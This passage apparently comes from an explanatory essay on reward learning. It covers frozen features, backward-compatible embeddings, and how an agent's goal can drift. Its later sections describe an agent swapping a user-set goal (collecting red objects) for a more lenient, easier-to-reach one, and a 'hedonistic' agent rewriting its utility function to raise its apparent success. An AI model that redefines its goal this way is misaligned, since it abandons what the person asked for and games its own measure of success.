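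Experiments suggest that freezing features works best when they are already good. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), freezing the features learned by the paper's own method consistently made the learned rewards more accurate, especially when there was little data. Features from a rival method, trained on several tasks at once, did better with further training than when frozen, once there was enough data. Freezing is harder to sustain when the environment changes. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) lets both the base features and the successor features adapt to new dynamics, and warns that this can lead to instability and interference.

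Engineers have developed a compromise for embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network produces for images or other items. When a company updates its network, other programs that rely on the old embeddings stop working. Hu, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings*, learn a function that turns new embeddings back into old ones, so those programs can run unchanged. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020) instead trains the new network to be compatible from the start, which avoids having to process stored images again. A reward function could be one of the programs that rely on the old embeddings. But no function can recover "red" from m alone, and a network that has to remain compatible is less free to improve.

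### Goals chosen for being reachable

All these safeguards depend on there being an original goal to protect. Amir and colleagues suggest that an agent choose its goals partly by whether it can reach the resulting telic states, and such an agent might not keep its original goal.

If the agent used reachability to choose between translations, it would tend to pick the most lenient one. "Collect objects with m above 0.3" also fits every object the agent has encountered, and it is easier to satisfy than either of the other rules because it accepts a bright blue object with m = 0.4. The goal could therefore drift towards whatever is easy to achieve without contradicting the agent's experience.

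*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes agents that judge the future by their current utility function from "hedonistic" ones that judge it by the utility function they will have later. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of achieving its current goal. It could adopt another goal that it would have a 90% chance of achieving, but it would then have only a 5% chance of achieving the first. The change raises its chance of success from 30% to 90% if success is judged by the later goal, but lowers it from 30% to 5% if judged by the current one.

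An agent that compares goals only by how reachable they are makes the first kind of judgement, so it adapts its goal. It keeps the original goal only if it still uses that goal to judge which others are worth adopting, as the algorithm that splits telic states partly does.

It can be reasonable for a person to adapt a goal. Someone who can't become a professional violinist may be happier aiming to play in an amateur orchestra. This reasoning doesn't apply to a robot asked to collect red objects, because the goal belongs to the person who set it.

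An agent that judges the future by its current utility function has a reason to protect that function, but protecting the formula isn't enough to preserve the agent's goal. If its first feature gradually changes from "red" to m, the agent can keep a weight of 1 on that feature and still end up collecting different objects.
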